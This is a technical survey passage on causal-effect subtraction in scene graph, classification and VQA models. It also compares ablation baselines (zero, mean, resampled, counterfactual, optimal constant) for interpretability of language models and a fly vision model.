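The TDE lowered ordinary recall for predicate classification from 67.9 to 51.4. Mean recall hides such losses because each relation counts for 2% of it. A network could miss every case of "on" and lose at most 2 points of mean recall, although "on" makes up about a third of the annotations.

Tang and colleagues examined the relations that the ordinary score got right and the TDE got wrong. Most were common relations that the TDE replaced with more specific ones, such as "standing on" or "parked on" instead of "on". The researchers attribute this to annotators' preference for simple words and the method's tendency to choose actions over vague prepositions. If an annotator wrote "on" for the dog on the surfboard, "standing on" counts as an error even though it is true.

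This probably explains some of the fall, but a more specific answer may also be false. The paper's supplement says that the TDE overemphasises actions, and gives an example where it predicted "holding" for a pole and a sign when "on" would be more natural. The paper's breakdown only counts which words replaced which, so people would have to check the new answers against the images to find out how many are correct.

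### What the subtraction isolates

Tang and colleagues present the TDE as the effect of what the network saw of the two objects, separate from the influence of context. A higher mean recall is weak evidence for this, because any rule that holds back common relations is likely to raise it. The formula for summed fusion provides a more direct check:

$$y = W_x x' + W_v v' + z' .$$

Here $x'$ is a joint representation of the two objects' features, $v'$ represents the union region, $z'$ is the contribution of the labels, and $W_x$ and $W_v$ are learned weights. The second run changes only $x'$, to a value $\bar{x}'$ computed from the mean features. The other terms cancel:

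$$\text{TDE} = W_x (x' - \bar{x}') .$$

The method therefore drops the terms for the labels and the union region from the ordinary score, and subtracts the value the feature term would have for average objects. Tang and colleagues also tested the feature term alone, so we can see what each step contributes.

| Score | Mean recall, predicate classification | Zero-shot recall, predicate classification | Sentence-to-graph retrieval |
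|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 15.8 | 14.5 | 39.9 |
| Feature term alone | 17.6 | 17.6 | 44.8 |
| Feature term minus its value for average objects (TDE) | 29.1 | 18.2 | 53.6 |

The second step accounts for most of the gain in mean recall, and the first for most of the gain in zero-shot recall. If $\bar{x}'$ depends only on the mean features, the second step subtracts the same number from a given relation's score for every pair of objects. This number is presumably larger for common relations such as "on". VTransE, one of the other two networks, seems to work this way, and its mean recall rose from 15.8 to 28.0. In MOTIFS, the labels also help to determine $x'$, so the number subtracted varies somewhat from pair to pair.

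One could set a similar penalty from how often each relation appears in the training data, without a causal graph. Tang and colleagues compared the TDE with methods that change the training, but not with this simpler correction. They do point out that the TDE improved results for some of the ten most frequent relations, such as "behind" and "above", which a penalty based only on frequency would not obviously do.

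The subtraction isolates the feature term's deviation from its average by construction, whatever the recall. But that term does not correspond exactly to the objects' visual content, because the TDE separates the network's branches, and each branch mixes content and context. MOTIFS computes each object's features using tentative labels and the other objects in the image, so context enters through $X$. The union region contains the objects, including the dog's legs, but with summed fusion, the subtraction cancels that region's contribution.

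The paper's other type of fusion multiplies the feature term by a gate that depends on all three inputs. The labels then don't cancel, because they affect how strongly the features count. This kind of interaction makes the TDE differ from the pure direct effect.

Tang and colleagues write that a zero vector would also work as the baseline, and that they chose the mean for "minor improvements". The main text gives no figures for the comparison. Under summed fusion, the choice of baseline changes only the handicap, the fixed amount subtracted from each relation's score. If the feature term is linear in $X$, the mean baseline gives every relation an average TDE of zero over the pairs used to compute the mean, so no relation starts with an advantage. With a zero baseline, the handicap consists of constants the network learned, which may also be larger for common relations. That would explain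 why the difference was small.

### Long-tailed classification and visual question answering

Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad Momentum Causal Effect*, applied the idea to image classifiers trained on many images of some classes and few of others. Training with momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, pushes the features of every image towards a direction typical of the common classes. Their method treats an image's component in this direction as a mediator and subtracts the scores the classifier would give if it received only that component.

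The baseline here is zero, and the mean appears in the mediator instead, because the researchers estimate the common direction from a moving average of the training features. On ImageNet-LT, which has between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, the subtraction changed accuracy as follows:

| Classes | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 training images | 67.9 | 62.7 |
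| 20 to 100 | 42.7 | 48.8 |
| Fewer than 20 | 14.7 | 31.6 |
| All | 48.6 | 51.8 |

For these results, the researchers multiplied the subtracted scores by 3, a value they chose on validation data. The definition of the TDE uses a factor of 1. Raising the factor steadily improves accuracy on rare classes and lowers it on common ones. The test set has equal numbers of each class, which favors a larger factor.

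Some preferences for a common class are also correct. In an object detection task, most candidate regions contain only background. Applying the subtraction to every class lowered average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 25.7 to 23.4, while exempting the background class raised it to 28.4.

In visual question answering, a network may answer from the question alone, for example by calling bananas yellow when the picture shows green ones. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) subtract the pure direct effect of the question, which leaves a total indirect effect instead of a TDE. In their second run, the network still receives the question, but a constant replaces the outputs of the branches that use the image. On VQA-CP, a benchmark whose test answers have different frequencies from its training answers, one network's accuracy rose from 38.46% to 55.05%.

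This result depended on the constant, which was the same for every answer to represent a blind guess. When Niu and colleagues instead based it on the frequencies of the training answers, which is closer to a mean baseline, accuracy was 38.06%, slightly below the original network. When they learned a separate constant for each answer without restriction, accuracy was 27.52%.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) questions what gains on this benchmark mean. Answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test, so a method can score well by avoiding them without making better use of the image. Even random guessing beat the best published methods on some question types. The paper does not test Counterfactual VQA, but that method's results raise the same concern. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 90.61% on yes/no questions, where avoiding the usual answer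 leaves only one alternative, but only from 43.20% to 45.61% on questions that ask for neither a yes/no answer nor a number.

### Work since 2025

Liu and colleagues group the TDE rule with other methods that adjust a network's outputs, and warn that such methods can worsen the recognition of common relations. They also object that existing methods address bias from the frequencies of relations but not from those of objects and pairs of objects. For example, "man" and "tree" are both common in Visual Genome but rarely form a pair. The second objection applies less well to the TDE, which keeps the labels of the particular pair in its second run.

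Their own method replaces the subtraction with learned corrections. A small module takes the frequencies of objects, objects appearing together, pairs and relations, and produces a separate correction for each triplet. "On" can then get one correction for a man and a chair and another for a cup and a table. They report higher mean recall than earlier methods, and better zero-shot recall. But the corrections come from dataset statistics, so they do not measure what any part of the network contributed to a prediction.

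Guang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE-SGG*, also compare against a counterfactual run but change what they remove. Their networks can describe relations in open-ended language, so they can easily produce a phrase that sounds plausible but does not fit the image. The researchers argue that blanking out a region is too crude a test because different relations depend on different evidence. For "cup on table", they disturb the cues that the table supports the cup, and for "inside", the cues of containment. They also change the background or colours, which should not change the score.

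A relation's final score is its ordinary score plus a bonus. The bonus grows with the drop in score when the relevant evidence is removed, and shrinks if irrelevant changes affect the score. Because the ordinary score is included, the network keeps the context terms that cancel under the TDE rule, which replaces the ordinary score with the difference between runs.

Guang and colleagues report a mean Recall@100 of 30.3 for predicate classification, slightly above the TDE's 29.1 with MOTIFS, and an ordinary recall of 75.1, compared with the TDE's 51.4. The networks and their training differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subtraction. But if the figures hold up, high mean recall does not require a large loss of ordinary recall, so it is harder to attribute all of the earlier fall in ordinary recall to the annotations.

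They also argue that recall cannot show whether a prediction rests on evidence in the image, so they test this separately by checking whether scores respond correctly to the two kinds of change. Their method does much better than earlier ones on these checks, but they trained it to respond to such changes, so some of the advantage is expected.

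## Mean baselines compared with other replacements

Tang and colleagues saw only minor improvements from using a mean baseline instead of zero in scene graph generation. The choice often matters more in language models, where researchers replace a component's output with zero, its mean, its value on a random input, its value on a matched counterfactual prompt, or an optimised constant. Most studies that compare these replacements let the rest of the network respond, so they measure total effects. For the total direct effect (TDE), part of the comparison can be derived algebraically.

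### Direct effects under each replacement

With a linear readout, a component with output $h$ has a TDE of $w \cdot (h - b)$ relative to a replacement $b$. Switching from the mean $\bar{x}$ to $b$ therefore changes the TDE by $w \cdot (\bar{x} - b)$. If $b$ is constant, this change is the same for every input with the same weights $w$, so it doesn't affect which of those inputs the component matters most for. It can still change which component ranks highest on an input.

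Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference on one sentence and 2 on average over the task's sentences.

| Replacement | Contribution after replacement | TDE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Values from two random sentences | 5 and −1 | −2 and 4 |
| Value from the same sentence with the names swapped | −3 | 6 |

The last row measures how much of the head's contribution depends on which name is which. Using a single random sentence as the replacement can reverse the sign, but the two results average to 1, which is the TDE relative to the mean.

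Averaging the TDE over many counterfactual prompts, which are altered versions of a sentence, gives the TDE relative to the mean of those prompts. A set of matched counterfactuals therefore works like a mean baseline with a narrow reference distribution.

Few studies compare replacements when measuring direct effects in real networks. Gould and colleagues' study of successor heads does, and its results with the mean and with resampling differed only modestly.

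### The least damaging constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* asks how well a network could have performed a task without a given component. Let $f(X, a)$ be the network's output on input $X$ when the component has the value $a$ and everything downstream is recomputed. Let $L$ measure how far this output is from the clean output $f(X)$. The *loss gap* of a constant $a$ is its average loss over the task's inputs,

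$$g(a) = E_X\big[L\big(f(X, a), f(X)\big)\big] ,$$

and the optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that minimises it. The paper uses the KL divergence for $L$. This measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical.

The loss gap for $a^*$ is never larger than the gap for the mean, because the mean is a constant and no constant has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. The gap for $a^*$ is also never larger than the gap for resampling. A resampled value $A$ is independent of the input under study, so its expected loss is $E[g(A)]$, which is at least $g(a^*)$ because $g(A)$ is at least $g(a^*)$ for every value of $A$.

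This guarantee applies only to the average loss, so the mean may still do better on a particular input. It also doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, which vary with the input and can preserve useful information about it. Because $a^*$ has no general formula, the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may not find the exact minimum.

Replacing a value with its mean can change a network's output even when another constant would not. For example, if a network outputs $a^2$, where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with mean 0, replacing $a$ with its mean changes the output from 1 to 0, while replacing it with the optimal constant 1 changes nothing. With squared error as the loss, the gap is 1 for the mean and 0 for the optimal constant.

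The researchers measured the loss gap of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers on the name task. For the matched counterfactuals, they replaced the names in each sentence with random distinct ones.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
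| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over the counterfactuals | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The mean gives about three times the optimal gap for the median component but almost twelve times the optimal gap when averaged over all components, so it must do especially badly for some of the components with large gaps.

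The last column compares each method's ranking of components by importance with the ranking from matched counterfactuals. The mean and resampling agree with that ranking about equally well, the optimal constant agrees better, and zero agrees much less. The paper treats matched counterfactuals as probably the best earlier measure, but they are not a ground truth, so agreement with them does not show which ranking is correct.

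The paper attributes all the excess over the optimal gap to spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. It illustrates the difference between spoofing and deletion with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. Without this information, the classifier should give each label a probability of ½, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it instead received the component's value from the other input, it would be certain of the wrong label, and its loss would be infinite.

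An optimised constant can also make a component look *less* important than it is. Gradient descent can settle on any value that keeps the output close to the original, including one that activates a mechanism the network doesn't normally use for the task. The paper acknowledges this possibility but argues that it is unlikely on complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt that argument, since they copy names when the usual heads are missing. Another limitation is that if a component always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no constant that works as a compromise between inputs.

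The choice of replacement also affects the evaluation of a *circuit*, a set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In the paper's search for circuits of 1,000 connections for the name task, optimal constants gave a loss gap 32% lower than matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampling.

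The researchers then compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand with the best circuits the search found. With optimal constants, a circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. With the other replacements, even smaller circuits had loss gaps 84 to 85% lower. The manual circuit therefore seems nearly as good as possible when evaluated with optimal constants, but poor when evaluated with the other replacements.

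All these results are total effects. For direct effects, the mean comes closer to the optimal constant. The paper shows that the mean minimises squared error when the output is linear in the component and the weights are independent of the component's value. In a transformer with a frozen normalisation scale $\sigma$, a component's output $h$ affects all the logits through the same matrix, divided by $\sigma$. The constant that minimises the squared error in the logits is then

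$$a^* = \frac{E[h/\sigma^2]}{E[1/\sigma^2]} .$$

This is a weighted mean that gives less weight to inputs with a larger scale. If the scale is nearly the same on every input, the weighted mean is close to the ordinary mean. The optimal constant for the KL divergence can still differ from the ordinary mean, since changes in the logits affect the probabilities more on some inputs than on others.

### Faithfulness scores for the same circuit

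A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* rescored three published circuits with different ablations. These tests replace many components or connections at once and let the circuit respond, so they don't measure the direct effect of any one component.

The first circuit, for the name task, was scored by the share of the logit difference it retained. Resampling activations from altered sentences gave systematically lower scores than averaging activations over those sentences. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers ablated whole components, but not when they ablated connections.

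Ablating connections instead of components changed the scores even more. When the researchers ablated the connections outside the circuit and kept only the token positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the correct name more than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The score divides by the full model's logit difference, so it can become extreme when that difference is close to zero.

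The second circuit is in a four-layer model that completes Python function documentation. It performed significantly better when the researchers ablated connections with mean values than with resampled ones.

The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything in the model with its mean gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling gave 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the result does not refute their claim.

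In a discussion of this work, one reader asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. On this view, researchers want the average output over all possible replacements, and mean ablation and a single resample both approximate it.

The researchers replied that resampling takes no more compute than mean ablation, since both replace activations. The reader had meant resampling many times and averaging the results, which does take more compute. The researchers also argued that mean ablation has its own purpose, because resampling biases the model towards a particular corrupted output.

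The sports result supports them for single replacements, but the 0% depends on which athletes they drew from. If the replacements came from any athlete, with the three sports equally common, and the ablated model always named the replacement's sport, it would be right a third of the time, as under mean ablation. Averaging over random replacements can therefore remove the bias towards one answer, even though each run still has it. This dispute hardly matters for a TDE with a linear readout.

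Another objection was that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. For example, finding everything needed to reproduce a behaviour from scratch requires zero ablation. The researchers agreed and said they meant this when they claimed that the ablation determines the task. They also accepted that a mean over general web text can replace zero ablation.

Researchers sometimes choose a replacement to push a model towards another answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) studies how a count in the prompt affects a model's choice between two answers. It uses the heads' outputs and the unembedding to rank heads by their direct contribution to the difference between the answers. It then measures the selected heads' total effect by replacing their outputs with either zeros or the mean over prompts with the opposite count.

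Zeroing the heads might change the answer just by disrupting the model. Replacing their outputs with the mean over the opposite cases tests whether the heads can move the model towards the other answer in a controlled way. The paper notes that they may do this even when zeroing them has little effect, because other components can preserve the original distinction. This mean is therefore not a neutral baseline, although researchers compute it like any other mean.

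### Findings that change with the replacement

Circuits can fail completely when researchers test them with a replacement other than the one used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that fewer connections carry out a behaviour, and finds the circuits by replacing the other connections' values with values from a corrupted prompt. When it rescored some of these circuits using means instead, circuits for the Python task with 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and 512 in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one with 512 in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under other replacements generally kept most of the model, which fits the paper's suggestion that the replacement matters more as researchers ablate more connections.

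*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a case where the choice of replacement affected the conclusion. Circuits had a small advantage on the group of inputs they came from, which might mean that the model uses somewhat different mechanisms for different groups. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling ($p \le 0.028$) but in none with means ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.21). With zeros, it vanished and even reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values rather than real specialisation.

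The mean ablation result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the core shared by all the circuits had an accuracy of at most 0.005 under mean ablation, so the researchers measured the advantages from near zero.

Other findings stay the same when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward layers are not specific to their tasks. Setting a task's own circuit to zero lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit, depending on the method used to find the circuits. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. This may be because the circuits for different tasks share most of their components, which would make such a broad comparison less sensitive to the replacement.

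Mean ablation can also fail to separate components that zero ablation distinguishes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads that emerge when language models are trained to reason. In preliminary experiments, practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished groups of heads, so the researchers used zero ablation. They interpret a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

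The groups of heads may differ mainly in their constant contributions, which mean ablation preserves, so the weak separation doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed.

### Scores from one replacement tested on another

Researchers often estimate the effects of ablations from gradients because testing every connection takes too long. These estimates assume a particular replacement, which may not be the one used to test them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example in which three search methods had failed to recover the known circuits of tiny compiled transformers. Those circuits were defined as the connections needed under zero ablation, but the searches used or approximated resampling. When the researchers redefined the circuits as the connections needed under resampling, and had all three methods ablate connections, every method recovered the circuits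 perfectly.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared replacements on a larger scale in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models. One method they tested, edge attribution patching, uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing what one component sends to another. They ran it with means and with matched counterfactuals on eleven combinations of task and model, and with optimised constants on three of these. They then built circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring connections and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. A score of zero is perfect, and random circuits scored about 0.7.

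| Task and model | Mean | Matched counterfactual | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Name task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Easier science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | – |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | – |

Matched counterfactuals did better than means in all eleven cases, including the six not in the table. However, Mueller and colleagues attribute this result partly to having also used matched counterfactuals to test the circuits. They add that counterfactuals isolate the difference between the two prompts more precisely.

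One test in the benchmark scores methods without relying on an ablation. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, then checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The mean scored 0.78, the optimised constant 0.77 and the matched counterfactual 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but matched counterfactuals lose their advantage when the scoring doesn't depend on them.

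Most of these connection scores estimate total effects, because the receiving component and everything after it can change in response. The exception is a connection that runs directly from a component to the output. Replacing what passes along it changes nothing else, so its effect is the component's TDE. The published results do not list these connections separately.

### FlyHack

In a network with a few hundred connections, researchers can test every one. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, ran these tests on flyvis, a model of motion vision whose structure follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The model represents 64 cell types and has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type to another. Researchers had trained 50 versions of flyvis to estimate motion in films, and Dhawan tested ten of them.

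Dhawan treats three replacements for a connection's signal as separate causal questions:

- *Zero* removes the signal.
- The *held-out mean* replaces it with its average over six other films, in which the patterns move in different directions.
- The *counterfactual* replaces it, frame by frame, with the signal from a film that elicits a different behaviour.

The two behaviours were the model's response to a moving striped pattern and its response to a pattern that inverts its contrast as it moves, which the model responds to as if it were moving backwards. Dhawan replaced each connection in turn and let the change carry through the rest of the network, so the measured effects are total effects. He then checked how well edge attribution patching predicted these effects.

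| Replacement assumed by the scores | Replacement in the test | Rank correlation, moving pattern | Rank correlation, inverting pattern | Separation of the top 20 | Share of the top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 48% |
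| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 57% |

Separation is the probability that a connection with one of the 20 largest measured effects scores higher than a connection outside that group. The last column is the share of those 20 connections that are also among the 20 highest-scoring.

The scores predict the measured effects well when both use the same replacement. When the replacements differ, the rank correlation over all 604 connections falls almost to zero, but the scores still place most of the important connections near the top. Dhawan concludes that these methods can find important connections under any of the three replacements, but that the sizes of their scores are meaningful only for the replacement they assume. Integrated Gradients showed a similar pattern, though its correlations for matching replacements were lower.

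Dhawan found that, for the held-out mean, the correlation among connections with large measured effects was 0.783 with matched scores but only 0.132 with mismatched ones. Disorder among connections with negligible effects therefore does not fully explain the drop. One possible cause is that changing the replacement can reverse an effect's sign while leaving it large. For example, replacing a signal of 5 with zero lowers it by 5, but replacing it with a mean of 10 raises it by 5.

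Important connections survive a mismatch only in part. Matched scores found about 13 of the 20 most important connections for the held-out mean, and mismatched scores found about 10. The top 20 by measured effect also depended on the replacement. On average, only 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements for the moving pattern, and 5.3 for the inverting pattern. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but most connections in a top-20 list from one replacement would likely drop out under at least one of the others.

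A mismatch is simple to correct for a TDE with a linear readout. The gradient doesn't depend on the replacement, so one can keep the weights $w$ and recompute $w \cdot (h - b)$ with the right value of $b$. This correction is exact for direct effects, but not for the total effects that Dhawan measured, because later parts of the network may respond nonlinearly.

### Leaks and faulty replacements

A mean baseline can also retain information it is meant to remove. Dhawan first averaged each connection's signal over time on the film he was testing. This removed the changes from frame to frame but kept information about which film the network was processing.

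The leak made very small circuits look sufficient. Dhawan searched for sets of connections that could reproduce the model's response to at least six of eight films when he replaced all the other connections. When he replaced them with means from the same film, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, and the sets it found had a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of these sets contained any path from the light-detecting cells to the part of the network that reads out the motion. The information had reached the output through the replacement values. When he used zeros instead, no search succeeded within 60 connections in any of the ten models.

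When prompts have different lengths, taking a separate mean at each position can leak information about a prompt. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own value. To prevent this, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* pools all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Errors in the code can matter as much as the choice of replacement. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines two ways of setting a head to zero. An attention layer combines its heads' results with a final matrix. A natural implementation zeros part of the layer's output after this step, but each part already contains contributions from every head, so the code does not remove the intended head.

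On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from zeroing each head before the matrix, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Zeroing before the matrix, which is the correct method, gave stable results, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the half of the process used to discover important heads and the half used to test them. The same error would affect mean ablation, because the mean of part of the combined output is not the mean of a head.

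### Choosing a replacement

The replacements differ in what they measure and in how they tend to fail:

| Replacement | Question answered | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | How much does the component contribute in all, including its constant part? | Zero represents absence, and the rest of the network can process it | Removes constants that later components rely on, so a total effect may reflect disruption |
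| Mean | How much does the component's departure from its usual output contribute? | The reference inputs define what is usual, and the network can process an average | Misses what all the reference inputs share, and can leak information about the input under study |
| Resampled value | How would the output change, on average, if the component had responded to another input? | The other inputs are a fair comparison, and there are enough samples | A single sample can push the network towards another input's answer |
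| Matched counterfactual | How much does the component's response to one specific change in the prompt matter? | The two prompts differ only in the relevant information | Misses everything the prompts share, and many tasks have no obvious matching prompt |
| Optimised constant | How well could the network do without information from the component? | The constant doesn't activate mechanisms the network wasn't using | May hide a component's importance by activating a backup, and costs more to compute |
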